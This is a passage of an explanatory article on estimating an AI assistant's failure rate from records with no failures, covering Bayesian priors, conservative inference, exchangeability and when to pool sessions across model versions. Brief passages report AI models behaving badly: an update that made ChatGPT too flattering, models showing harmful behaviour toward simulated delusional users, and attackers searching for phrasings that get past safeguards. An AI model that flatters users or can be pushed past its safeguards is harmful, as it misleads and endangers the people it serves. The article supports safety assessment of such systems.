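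| 1,000 | 2,988 | 1,918 | 2,991 |
| 100,000 | 30.0 | 19.2 | 30.0 |
| 10 million | 0.300 | 0.192 | 0.300 |

As the record grows, the uniform and Tasche bounds soon become indistinguishable, but the Jeffreys bound stays about 36% below them. Enough data usually make the choice of prior unimportant. Here the gap persists because it comes mainly from the priors' different values of a, and a record without failures increases only b.

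Smaller values of a give even lower bounds. For the 167 patients given the new contrast agent, Winkler and colleagues reduced both of the prior's parameters from 1 towards 0. The 95% bound fell from 1.8% to arbitrarily close to zero, even though all the priors they tried were symmetrical and some are standard "noninformative" choices. More sessions without incidents will not show which prior is right, so the assessor needs to justify the choice.

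### How many clean units a target requires

To plan a test, the assessor turns the formula around. To show that the failure rate is no higher than a target t, the number of clean units must be at least:

n = ln(1 − γ) / ln(1 − t), or about 3/t at the 95% level

| Target failure rate | Clean units needed at 95% |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |
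| 1 in 1 million | 2,995,731 |
| 1 in 1 billion | about 3 billion |

A target of one in a million therefore takes about three million clean units at 95% confidence, 2.3 million at 90%, and 4.6 million at 99%. A service with 100,000 sessions a day would collect three million in a month. Less strict targets need far fewer units. *CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates AI control policies in simulated environments, calculates that about 45 clean episodes are enough to show a failure rate of at most 5% at 90% confidence.

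Some industries have set targets that are too strict to verify this way. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement for civil transport aircraft of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation, a figure that excludes software faults. Showing that a system met such a target would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. At 100,000 sessions a day, the AI service would need 82 years to collect three billion sessions, and would presumably have changed models many times by then.

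*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) offers a way to reduce the number of test runs needed for ordinary programs. If the developer can prove mathematically that the program works correctly on most inputs, any failures must lie in the region the proof does not cover. The overall failure rate is the share of inputs in that region, w, multiplied by the failure rate inside it. The tester can then sample only from that region and needs about 3w/t clean runs instead of 3/t. If the region contains one input in 1,000, a target failure rate of one in a billion requires about three million clean runs.

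Nobody can yet prove much about all the outputs of a large language model, but the software around it can sometimes make a particular failure impossible in some sessions. Suppose the assistant can send money only when a payment tool is switched on, which happens in one session in 100. If a failure means a wrong payment, none can occur in the other 99. To show that wrong payments happen in at most one session in a million, the assessor then needs about 30,000 clean sessions with the tool on. This reduces the total number of sessions needed only in a test, where the assessor can switch the tool on every time. In ordinary use, it still takes three million sessions to collect 30,000 with the tool on.

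A system also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. A system with a true failure rate of one in two million, half the target, has only a 22% chance of getting through three million sessions without a failure. At one in ten million the chance is 74%, so an organisation that requires zero failures will often reject systems that meet its target.

A test with one failure can still support the target, but it takes about 4.7 million sessions instead of three million. The assessor has to choose between the two plans beforehand. If they plan to stop at three million but continue to 4.7 million after seeing one failure, the system gets two chances to pass, so a system with a failure rate of exactly one in a million would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

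Kaur also distinguishes bounding a failure rate from showing that a system is better than some alternative. Suppose a developer says that a new model produces harmful output for one prompt in 2,000, and a sceptic suspects one in 1,000. After 520 clean prompts, the odds on the sceptic's figure fall only to 77% of what they were, because both rates would usually give a clean result. Halving the odds takes 1,386 clean prompts, and reducing them tenfold takes 4,602. If the dispute is between one in a million and one in two million, it takes 1,000 times as many. A 95% bound can be calculated from any sample size, so publishing one doesn't show that the test was large enough to settle such a dispute.

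### Forecasting the next sessions

To forecast whether the next m sessions will all be clean, the assessor averages (1 − p)ᵐ over the posterior. Under the uniform prior, the posterior density after n clean sessions is (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ, and the average is:

∫ (1 − p)ᵐ × (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. Tasche's prior gives n/(n + m), which is practically the same for large n.

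After a million clean sessions, the chance that the next ten million will also be clean is therefore about 1 in 11, or 9%. Under the Jeffreys prior, it is roughly the square root of n/(n + m), or 30%. The choice of prior changes this forecast more than threefold, although it changed the bound by about a third.

Putting the posterior mean of about one in a million into (1 − p)ᵐ would give only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of ten million clean sessions. The averaged figure is much higher because the true rate may be well below the mean. The posterior probability that the rate is under one in ten million is nearly 10%, and in that case ten million clean sessions would be unsurprising.

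The full forecast is the beta-binomial distribution, which gives the probability of every possible number of failures. If B(x, y) is the beta function, the constant that makes the area under a beta curve equal to 1, the probability of k failures in the next m sessions is:

C(m, k) × B(a + k, b + n + m − k) / B(a, b + n)

Suppose a system has run a million sessions without a failure and will run ten million more. With the uniform prior, each possible number of future failures is about 10/11 as likely as the number before it, so zero is the most likely, at only 9%. The average is ten failures, and there is a 14% chance of more than 20. A company that wants to be 95% sure of having enough staff to handle the failures should plan for 31. A binomial calculation with p fixed at one in a million also gives an average of ten, but puts the chance of more than 20 at well under 1%.

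Under these formulas, the record must contain about m sessions, all without a failure, to give an even chance that the next m will also be failure-free, and 19 times m to give a 95% chance. For example, a developer who wants to be 95% sure of a million sessions without a failure needs a record of 19 million failure-free sessions.

The forecast falls towards zero as m grows, however long the record, because a beta prior gives no probability to a failure rate of exactly zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) allows for the possibility that a program has no faults. It finds the lowest forecast consistent with a few of the assessor's stated beliefs, such as a 90% probability that the program is fault-free. As m grows, that forecast falls only as far as the lowest posterior probability of fault-freeness those beliefs allow.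 Believing that a program may be fault-free can make sense if it is small and carefully checked, but is much harder to defend for a language model that faces open-ended requests. Without that belief, an assessor should expect a failure eventually.

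## Choosing the prior

A credible bound depends on the prior, and it depends most heavily on the prior when the record has no failures. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, describe three assessors whose beta priors all have a mean failure rate of 1 in 10,000. Suppose the system then completes 30,000 sessions. The table gives each assessor's 95% credible bound, in failures per million sessions:

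| Prior (a, b) | Before the record | After 30,000 clean sessions | After 30,000 sessions with three failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 20,000) | 240 | 95 | 180 |
| (1, 10,000) | 300 | 75 | 190 |
| (0.1, 1,000) | 580 | 19 | 210 |

The expected number of failures is three under all three priors. If three are observed, the assessors share a best estimate of 1 in 10,000, and their bounds are nearly equal. With no failures, the highest bound is five times the lowest.

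The third assessor starts with the highest bound and ends with the lowest because a small value of a concentrates probability near zero and balances it with a small chance of much higher rates. This assessor begins with an 83% probability that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, against about 60% for the other two. The clean record rules out the high rates but leaves the probability near zero in place. A single failure would have removed most of that probability, but with a clean record the assessor cannot discover that it was unjustified.

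### Priors that claim no knowledge

An assessor can try to avoid arguing over the prior by using a standard one. In *The distribution of defaults and Bayesian model validation*, Dwyer derived the posterior for a credit portfolio with no defaults to set an upper bound on its probability of default (PD). According to Tasche, Dwyer discussed the uniform prior as a way to do without expert judgment. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, prefer the uniform prior to the usual alternatives. They found that it is one of only two common "noninformative" priors that agree with the rule of three. This agreement makes the bound easy to check.

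Winkler and colleagues object to the weight that the uniform prior gives to failure rates above one half. This does little harm when calculating an upper bound, because even a short clean record rules such rates out. The uniform prior also gives a probability of only one in a million to rates below one in a million, so a very good system needs a long record to get a low bound. This is a disadvantage for the developer, but erring towards a high bound is probably better for a safety claim.

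The Jeffreys prior is mathematically attractive because, unlike the uniform prior, it leads to the same conclusions whether the assessor works with the failure rate, its logarithm or the odds of failure. But its density rises without limit towards zero, so it favours low failure rates, as a clean record already does. After 1,000 clean sessions, it gives a 3.6% probability to rates below one in a million, compared with 0.1% under the uniform prior. An assessor who uses it on a clean record should be able to explain why such low rates are plausible, which requires knowledge that the prior was supposed to make unnecessary.

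Setting both a and b to zero is the extreme case, and it gives no usable bound when no failures have been observed, although the prior looks neutral because its posterior mean is the observed rate, k/n. After n clean sessions, the posterior density is proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹/p. The area under this curve between one in ten million and one in a million is about the same as the area between one in a hundred million and one in ten million, and the same holds for every smaller tenfold range. The total area is therefore infinite, so the assessor can't calculate what share of it lies below any given rate. Cutting the curve off just above zero makes the area finite, but as the cut-off approaches zero, so does the 95% bound, which returns the assessor to the zero estimate that the prior was meant to prevent. Tasche's prior avoids this because its infinite area lies near a failure rate of 1, where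 one clean session makes it finite.

A further option is a uniform prior with a cap. Tasche suggests assuming that the long-run PD is no higher than 10%. With one default among 250 borrowers, the posterior mean is 0.79% with or without the cap. For the assistant with 1,000 clean sessions, a 10% cap also leaves the 95% bound at 0.30%. Lower caps do change it:

| Highest failure rate allowed | 95% bound after 1,000 clean sessions |
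|---|---|
| 10% | 0.30% |
| 0.5% | 0.29% |
| 0.3% | 0.23% |
| 0.1% | 0.09% |

The cap makes no difference when it is far above the bound, but it largely determines the bound when the two are close, as in the last row, where the assessor has assumed the conclusion.

### An expert's prior

Kiefer (2007), in *The Probability Approach to Default Probabilities*, argues that people who work with loans know a good deal about default rates and should put that knowledge into the prior. Kiefer asked an experienced industry expert about a group of medium-risk loans. The expert's median for the PD was 1%. Told to suppose that the true figure was below 1%, the expert split that range at 0.75%, and the corresponding question about the upper half gave 1.25%. Kiefer fitted a beta distribution with a = 6.8 and b = 647 to these answers. For comparison, he invented a less confident expert with a = 1.5 and b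 = 150. With no defaults, the estimates are:

| Loans | Posterior mean, Kiefer's expert | Posterior mean, less confident expert | 90% confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.02% | 0.93% | 20.6% |
| 100 | 0.90% | 0.60% | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.41% | 0.13% | 0.23% |

With ten loans, the confidence bound is almost useless and the expert's figure is sensible. With 1,000 loans, the expert's best estimate is higher than the 90% bound. Under the expert's prior, the chance of seeing no defaults in 1,000 loans was less than 1 in 500. An assessor who sees such a result should suspect that the prior is wrong, or that the record is missing failures, before averaging the two.

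Kiefer also criticises the use of confidence bounds as estimates. If five of 100 loans default, using the 90% upper bound as the estimate gives a default probability of 9.1% and a survival probability of 97.5%, which add up to more than 100%. The criticism is fair if a bank uses the bound as its best estimate, but it doesn't apply to a bound reported as a bound, because two upper bounds need not add up to 100%.

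A fitted prior can imply beliefs that the expert never expressed. Winkler and colleagues construct a prior for the new contrast agent, which caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. They set the prior's mean at the old agent's known rate of 0.15% and assume a 95% chance that the new agent's rate is below 0.75%. The beta distribution that fits these modest-sounding judgments has a = 0.042 and b = 27.96. After the 167 patients, it gives a 95% bound of 0.11%, compared with 1.8% from the rule of three. This bound is below the old agent's rate, so the new agent appears safer, although an agent as risky as the old one would usually cause no serious reactions in 167 patients either.

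The conclusion came mostly from the prior. Before the first patient, this distribution gives an 89% probability that the new agent is safer than the old one, and a 66% probability that its reaction rate is below one in a million. A mean and a high percentile don't show how the expert would spread probability near zero, and fitting a beta distribution to them produced a very small a, which put most of the probability there. Kiefer avoided this by also asking about the lower half of the range. Whatever questions the assessor asks, they should tell the expert what the fitted prior implies and refit it if the expert disagrees.

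A suitable expert is harder to find for AI. Kiefer's expert had probably seen many similar portfolios over many years. The person who knows most about a new assistant usually works for its developer, has an interest in a low estimate, and has experience mainly with earlier systems. If those systems have records, the assessor can use the records directly.

### Priors from other portfolios and earlier systems

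Orth fits the prior to data from other groups of borrowers. The method, known as empirical Bayes, assumes that each group's default rate is a draw from one beta distribution, and it estimates a and b from the average of the groups' observed rates and the spread between them. Each group's estimate is then a weighted average:

Estimate = (a + b)/(a + b + n) × prior mean + n/(a + b + n) × observed rate

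Orth applied this to 130 governments with 15 defaults in total, and took the prior largely from 5,355 North American companies with 755 defaults. No government rated BBB had defaulted within a year. The method replaced that zero with 0.20%, the same as the figure for companies. Governments rated B had enough defaults to move the estimate from the companies' 4.47% to 3.88%. The estimate for the top grade, AAA, stayed at zero because the companies had no defaults there either, so borrowing from other records without failures doesn't solve the problem of a zero estimate.

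Suppose a developer's earlier assistants give a prior with a = 1 and b = 1,999, which has a mean of 1 in 2,000. After 1,000 sessions without a failure, the new assistant's posterior mean is 1 in 3,000 and its 95% bound is 0.10%, a third of the usual 0.30%. Two-thirds of the weight behind that result comes from other systems, so anyone quoting it should name those systems.

Orth used simulations to test what happens when the groups differ. When companies moved between rating grades 1.25 times as fast as governments, and so defaulted more often, borrowing from the company data made the estimates for governments more accurate at every grade. At 1.5 times it still usually helped, even though BBB companies were then about twice as likely as BBB governments to default within a year. At 1.75 times it made most estimates worse. Because the companies were always the riskier group, the errors overstated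 the governments' risk. An assessor who takes a prior from chatbots that only answer questions, and applies it to an agent that can send money, would risk understating the agent's failure rate.

A hierarchical prior also treats the quality of the development process as uncertain. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) formalises an argument that builders of safety-critical systems often make informally, that a system can be trusted because similar ones built in the same way worked. In this model, the process produces systems with different failure rates, each system succeeds or fails on its own tasks, and the assessor uses the earlier systems' records to estimate how good the process is.

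In the simplest example, a system either never fails or fails once in 1,000 tasks. The assessor starts with a 5% doubt that the process is good, meaning that at least 90% of the systems it produces never fail. Ten earlier systems with 10,000 failure-free tasks each reduce the doubt to 2.1%. A million failure-free tasks each would barely change that figure, since 10,000 are already enough to expose a system that fails once in 1,000. Fifty systems with 10,000 failure-free tasks each reduce the doubt to 0.05%. But if the faulty systems fail only once in a million tasks, the same fifty records reduce it only to 4.8%.

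More systems are therefore worth more than longer records, and AI developers are short of comparable systems. Few have released fifty products built in the same way, and a laboratory that changes its training methods with each model is not sampling from one process. (Older versions of the same system raise a separate question about pooling.)

### The belief that a system never fails

Beta priors rule out a failure rate of exactly zero, but some assessors want to allow for it. In *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015) define a perfect system as one that will never fail in a specific operating environment, however long it runs. They apply the idea only to systems simple enough to be "possibly perfect", for which they think a claim of perfection can be more believable than a claim of one failure in a billion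 hours. Evidence that the design was simple enough to get right can support the claim of perfection, whereas claiming a tiny failure rate seems to imply that the system has faults.

If θ is the prior probability of perfection, then after n clean sessions it becomes:

θ / (θ + (1 − θ) × average of (1 − p)ⁿ over the imperfect cases)

The result depends heavily on what the assessor believes about those imperfect cases. If the prior probability of perfection is 10% and an imperfect system's failure rate has a uniform prior, 1,000 clean sessions raise the probability of perfection to 99% and lower the 95% credible bound on the failure rate to exactly zero. With the second prior in this section's first table, which has a mean of 1 in 10,000, the same sessions raise the probability of perfection only to 10.9%. The uniform prior gives the higher figure because it implies that an imperfect system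 would almost certainly have failed within 1,000 sessions. A developer could choose the uniform prior in good faith and claim perfection after a day's use.

The belief that a language model never fails is hard to defend, both because requests to it are open-ended and because of how it produces text. The model usually picks each word, or part of a word, at random according to calculated probabilities, and the standard calculation gives every item in its vocabulary a probability above zero. Unless the developer cuts off the unlikely items, any harmful sentence has some chance of appearing.

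The ordinary software around the model is a better candidate. Suppose a short piece of code blocks any payment to an account that is not on an approved list, and a failure means that such a payment goes through. Zhao and colleagues explain a result by Bev Littlewood and John Rushby for systems with two safeguards, one of them possibly perfect. If the assistant attempts a forbidden payment in 0.3% of sessions, and the code has a 1% probability of being imperfect, the probability of a failure in any one session is at most:

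0.3% × 1% = 0.003%

The calculation assumes the worst case, in which imperfect code lets through every forbidden payment. It also assumes that, given the two figures, whether the code is imperfect is independent of when the assistant errs. If the assessor is only 95% confident in each figure, the two 5% doubts add up to at most 10%, so confidence in the product is at least 90%. Most of the improvement comes from the 1%, so that figure needs evidence, such as a proof or a thorough code review.

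### Conservative Bayesian inference

Each of these methods produces a complete prior distribution, which assessors can seldom justify. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few probabilities that the evidence supports, considers every prior consistent with them, and reports the worst result that any of those priors gives. Salako and Zhao give the example of an assessor who is 90% confident that a system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, partly because its developers had to meet a strict safety standard.

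Suppose that before seeing an AI assistant's record, an assessor can justify only the claim that there is a 90% probability that its failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000. The assistant then completes 1,000 sessions without a failure, and a customer wants to know the chance that it will complete the next 1,000 without one too.

Infinitely many priors agree with the assessor's statement. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) proves that the search needs only one point in each range. Here that means one failure rate x₁, no higher than 1 in 10,000, with a probability of 90%, and another rate x₂, above 1 in 10,000, with the remaining 10%. The chance of another 1,000 clean sessions is then:

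[0.9(1 − x₁)²⁰⁰⁰ + 0.1(1 − x₂)²⁰⁰⁰] / [0.9(1 − x₁)¹⁰⁰⁰ + 0.1(1 − x₂)¹⁰⁰⁰]

The worst value of x₁ is the highest one allowed, 1 in 10,000. The worst x₂ is an intermediate rate, because the clean record makes a very high rate too improbable to lower the forecast much, while a rate just above 1 in 10,000 fits the record well but barely lowers the forecast. According to the paper's result for records without failures, the worst x₂ is the one at which the forecast equals (1 − x₂)ᵐ × (m + n)/n. With m and n both 1,000, this gives an x₂ of about 1 in 1,220 and a forecast of 88%.

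A smooth beta prior with a = 1 and the same 90% belief gives a 96% chance of no failures and a 4% chance of at least one. The chance of at least one failure could be as high as 12% under another prior that fits the assessor's statement equally well.

The same approach gives an upper bound on the failure rate. For a claim that the rate is at most u, the worst prior again puts 90% at 1 in 10,000, but it puts the other 10% just above u. The lowest possible confidence in the claim is:

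0.9(0.9999)¹⁰⁰⁰ / [0.9(0.9999)¹⁰⁰⁰ + 0.1(1 − u)¹⁰⁰⁰]

Setting this equal to 95% gives a u of 0.085%. The table shows how both results change with the strength of the initial belief:

| Prior probability that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | Worst-case 95% bound | Worst-case chance that the next 1,000 sessions are clean |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.52% | 43% |
| 50% | 0.30% | 75% |
| 90% | 0.085% | 88% |

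A 50% belief gives the same bound as the rule of three. A 10% belief gives a higher bound because the worst prior puts 90% of its probability on a rate just above the claim. The uniform prior spreads that probability over rates that the record easily rules out. Without any stated beliefs, the method would give no bound, since a prior could put all its probability on one rate above the claim and no record would change that.

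### The charge of pessimism

The obvious objection to these worst-case priors is that no assessor thinks the assistant's failure rate is either exactly 1 in 10,000 or exactly 1 in 1,220. Using such priors can also require many more demands without a failure. Under a uniform prior, 4,602 are enough for a 99% chance that the next 46 will also be free of failures. The 2025 paper kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rate, then searched for the worst case. This raised the requirement to between about 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where the ranges began and ended.

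The paper replies that the worst-case prior represents what the assessor has not yet given a reason to exclude, rather than what the assessor believes. An assessor who finds the result absurd must know something that the stated probabilities leave out, and can add it. As the assessor states probabilities for more and narrower ranges, the result approaches the ordinary Bayesian one.

Zhao and colleagues showed in 2015 how much such additions can achieve. Their assessor gives a 50% probability to perfection and a 1% probability to failure rates above 1 in 1,000. In the worst case, even an endless clean record raises the probability of perfection only to 50.5%, because it can't distinguish a perfect system from one that almost never fails. They then exclude priors that they think no reasonable assessor would hold, such as those that put a lump of probability on a single non-zero rate, and limit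 the rest of the prior to beta distributions without peaks at both ends. With these restrictions, the probability of perfection is at least 78% after 10,000 clean demands and at least 96% after 100,000. The assessor has to make these exclusions before seeing the record, since otherwise they could be used to get rid of an unwelcome answer. The restriction to beta distributions is also partly for convenience, and Zhao and colleagues offer it only as an illustration.

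Winkler and colleagues object to any caution in the inputs. They want assessors to be "candid" and report the whole posterior, because a pessimistic input can produce an optimistic conclusion, as it did when a high false-positive rate made a baby's illness look unlikely. Conservative Bayesian inference largely avoids this problem by fixing the final claim first and then finding the worst prior for that claim, which is why the forecast and the bound above had different worst-case priors. The worst case suits an assessor who has to defend a safety claim to people with reason to doubt it, but a candid posterior is better for someone setting a price or choosing between two systems, because errors in either direction hurt them.

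The result is conservative only about the prior and still assumes that the record and the statistical model are correct. Salako and Zhao found that even slight doubts about independence can eventually reverse the gain from further clean tests. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a similar weakness in assessments of driverless-car software. If the log doesn't show whether each failure was a false alarm or a missed hazard, an assessor who tries to use it cautiously can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

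The assessor must also justify the 90%, and how best to turn evidence into such probabilities remains an open problem. A developer who can justify only a weak belief could deploy the system in stages, an approach that Salako and Muhammad describe from earlier work on driverless cars. The developer starts with little exposure, calculates a worst-case forecast for a limited period ahead, and expands use as operation without incidents improves the forecast. For example, an AI developer could give an agent access to a few customers' payments before extending that access to all customers' payments.

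## Deciding which records can be pooled

The methods so far take n, the number of clean exposure units, as given, but the assessor has to decide which sessions to count. Suppose 600 of the assistant's 1,000 clean sessions ran on an earlier version of the model and 400 on the current one. Counting all 1,000 gives a 95% bound of 0.30%, while counting only the 400 on the current version gives 0.75%. Neither group contains a failure, so the assessor can't use the outcomes to choose between the two counts.

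### What exchangeability means

Let X₁ be 1 if the first session fails and 0 if it doesn't, and so on up to Xₙ. The sessions are *exchangeable* if the assessor gives a record the same probability after any reordering π of its outcomes:

P(X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ) = P(X₁ = x_π(1), …, Xₙ = x_π(n))

To treat three sessions with one failure as exchangeable, an assessor must think the failure equally likely to come first, second or third. This judgment depends on what the assessor knows. An assessor who learns that the third session ran on a new version, and expects that version to fail more often, can no longer treat the three as exchangeable.

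Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence. Suppose the assessor thinks the failure rate is either 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, with equal probability. The first session then has about a 0.5% chance of failing. If it fails, the higher rate becomes 99% probable, and the chance that the second session fails rises to almost 1%. The outcomes are exchangeable, because their order doesn't matter, but they are not independent. The assessor can learn from the record only because of this dependence. After 1,000 clean sessions, the chance that the next one fails drops to about 0.01%.

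*de Finetti Style Theorems With Applications to Network Analysis* (2021) gives a geometric example. Someone cuts a square into two triangles, picks one at random and scatters all the points inside it. Any single point could be anywhere in the square, but seeing one point reveals which triangle holds the rest.

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed in 1931 that every endless exchangeable sequence of zeros and ones has this structure. As Imperial College London's *The De Finetti 0-1 Representation Theorem* sets out, there is always a probability distribution Q for which a particular record of n sessions with k failures has the probability:

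P(record) = ∫ pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dQ(p)

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. In words, the assessor can reason as if one unknown failure rate p applied to every session and the sessions failed independently at that rate. The rate p is the share of sessions that would fail in the long run, and Q is the prior. An assessor who judges the sessions exchangeable has therefore already accepted the binomial model, and only the choice of prior remains.

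The proof begins with N sessions, of which K fail. Since every order is equally likely, the first n sessions are like n balls drawn without replacement from an urn of N balls, K of them red. If N is much larger than n, removing n balls hardly changes the mix, so the draws are almost independent, each red with probability K/N. As N grows, the assessor's distribution for K/N approaches Q.

No version of a model runs forever, but the theorem holds approximately for long finite runs. *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* shows that if n sessions come from a run of N exchangeable ones, the formula's error in any probability is at most 4n/N. For 1,000 sessions from a run of a million, the error is therefore at most 0.4 percentage points. If the 1,000 sessions come from a pilot that ends after 1,200, the bound is above 100% and so guarantees nothing.

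### Pooling within classes

When some labels do matter, the assessor may still be able to pool sessions that share a label. Saarela, Stephens and Moodie (2020), in *The role of exchangeability in causal inference*, explain de Finetti's definition of *partial exchangeability*, under which reordering outcomes within a class leaves the probability of the record unchanged, but moving them between classes may not. Each class j then has its own failure rate pⱼ:

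P(record) = ∫ ∏ⱼ pⱼ^kⱼ (1 − pⱼ)^(nⱼ − kⱼ) dQ(p₁, p₂, …)

Here ∏ⱼ means multiplying over the classes, and Q is a joint prior for all the rates. Q determines how much the assessor can learn about one class from another. If the rates are equal under Q, the whole record is exchangeable again, and both versions of the assistant have a bound of 0.30%. If the rates are unrelated under Q, each version's bound depends only on its own sessions, and the bounds are 0.50% for the earlier version and 0.75% for the current one. A hierarchical prior, under which the rates are separate draws from one unknown distribution, lies between these two cases.

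When a bank pools borrowers by rating grade, it has already used most of what it knows about their differences to assign the grades. AI records seldom contain enough detail for such sorting. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, for example, the field for an agent's access to tools is "unknown" in all 487 records, so nobody can use it to separate agents that can send money from agents that only answer questions.

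### Users, uses, versions and attackers

Suppose a law firm and a travel agency use the same model. An assessor may have no idea which is more likely to see a failure, but a failure at the law firm would be a stronger warning about the law firm's next session than about the travel agency's. The assessor therefore can't treat individual sessions as interchangeable between the two. Treating whole customers as interchangeable is easier to defend, provided that future customers resemble those in the record. The resulting bound applies to the average failure rate across customers and may be too low for the law firm.

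Different uses of a model, such as drafting letters and preparing payments, usually belong in separate classes. The same conversation can also go differently depending on how the user reaches the model. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations in which a second model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. They tested two OpenAI models in the ChatGPT interface and through the API, which programmers use. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT, while GPT-5 showed somewhat less, although OpenAI's documentation presents the API versions as a way to evaluate the models in ChatGPT. A developer therefore can't add incident-free API tests to a record of ChatGPT sessions, or correct for the difference with one fixed factor.

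New versions of a model usually score better on average, but they can still fail where the old version succeeded. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared successive versions of small open models. On one set of coding problems, the older model in each pair solved between 43 and 125, and the newer one failed 10 to 17 of those. The models always chose their most probable output, so random variation doesn't explain the losses. Larger commercial models may lose less with each update, but an assessor would need evidence of that before pooling their versions.

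Attackers are the hardest case, because they search for failures. Suppose exactly one of 10,000 phrasings gets past the assistant's safeguards, and an attacker tries them one by one. The first attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. After 9,000 unsuccessful attempts, only 1,000 phrasings remain and the chance on the next attempt is 1 in 1,000, so a failure becomes more likely as the clean record grows. Once the attacker finds the phrasing, they will use it again. The attacker's sessions therefore aren't exchangeable even with each other, because a run of clean sessions followed by a run of failures is much more probable than the same outcomes mixed together.

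*RealHarm* (2025) attributes 15% of the language-model incidents it collected to intentional abuse, 76% to flaws in the model and 9% to technical flaws. Pooling attackers' sessions with the rest could still be unsafe, because attackers' share of all sessions could be far smaller than 15%. If attackers accounted for one session in 1,000 and 15% of the failures, their sessions would fail about 176 times as often as everyone else's.

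Borrowers rarely look for ways to default, so banks can ignore this problem except in cases of fraud.

### What to test when there are no failures

Suppose the earlier version of the assistant ran 500 of the 1,000 sessions with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, and the current version ran the other 500 with a rate of 1 in 1,000. The chance of a clean record is 58%, the same as if both versions had the average of those rates. The assessor therefore can't tell from a clean record whether the two versions fail equally often or the current one fails ten times as often as the earlier one.

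When neither version has failed, a Bayesian calculation can favor pooling because of its prior rather than the data. In the record of 600 and 400 clean sessions, the two versions might share one failure rate or have separate, unrelated ones. If these possibilities start at even odds and the rates have uniform priors, the clean record raises the odds on a shared rate to about 240 to 1. This happens only because the uniform prior puts most of its weight on high failure rates, which makes two separate low rates an unlikely coincidence. With priors that have a mean of 1 in 10,000, the odds stay at almost exactly 1 to 1.

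The assessor can, however, compare events that are more common than failures, such as refusals, automatic flags or complaints. Suppose users complained about 30 of the 1,000 sessions:

| | Earlier version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 600 | 400 |
| Failures | 0 | 0 |
| Complaints | 12 (2.0%) | 18 (4.5%) |

If the version made no difference, the current version's sessions would on average contain 40% of the complaints, or 12. They contain six more than that. A permutation test shows how easily chance could produce such a gap:

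1. Leave the complaints where they are and shuffle the version labels among the 1,000 sessions.
2. Count the complaints in the 400 sessions that now have the "current" label.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and record how often the count differs from 12 by six or more.

The test's p-value is 3.6%, the share of shuffles that produce a difference in complaints at least as large as the observed one. An assessor who had set a 5% threshold would conclude that the versions differ and stop pooling their records. If a few customers made most of the complaints, the assessor should instead keep each customer's records together when shuffling. The same test on failures would always give a p-value of 100%, because every shuffle leaves zero failures in both groups.

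A result above 5% is only weak support for pooling. If the current version had really doubled the complaint rate from 2% to 4%, a test with these numbers of sessions would miss it more than half the time. An assessor who compares many labels has the opposite problem. Twenty independent comparisons at the 5% level have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, so the assessor should choose the comparisons in advance and use a stricter threshold for each. Complaints and failures can also have different causes, and a new version could be more irritating without being more dangerous. (Whether such events can help to estimate the failure rate itself is a separate question.)

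Another drawback of comparing live sessions is that the two versions may have had different users. A developer can avoid this by giving both versions the same requests. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of requests for which the type of outcome changes, such as from an answer to a refusal. It notes that a change may be an improvement, and that the measure misses changes in an answer's content that leave the outcome type the same.

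The developer also needs to know how often a single version's results change on repetition. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of OpenAI models in which the same version gave a different result on repetition 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. A 5% difference between versions might therefore reflect only this variation.

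Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues devised a much more sensitive permutation test in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025). They send a model the single letter "x" many times and record the probabilities it assigns to the possible first pieces of its reply. They then compare the averages from two periods and shuffle the samples between the periods to see how large a difference chance would produce. In experiments, the test could detect a single step of additional training. It can't show whether a change affects safety, but an assessor can use it to decide when to stop assuming that the model is the same. Only 23% of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on one large platform returned the necessary probabilities.

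### When the system or its surroundings change

Commercial AI products change often. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) lists 29 dated changes to ChatGPT and related OpenAI products between October 2024 and October 2025, about one every 12 days. They include new models, web search, an agent that can act for the user, and the withdrawal of an update that had made the model too flattering. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue that developers should retest the affected parts after any change to a model, prompt, policy or tool, because evidence from the previous configuration may no longer be valid.

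Providers don't announce every change. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 model services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, an average of 0.86 per service per year. At that rate, if changes come at random, a year-long record has a 58% chance of spanning at least one. Rates differed greatly between providers, and the researchers found no changes among OpenAI's 19 services. They couldn't confirm the suspected changes. Two providers declined to give details, although one said it made changes regularly.

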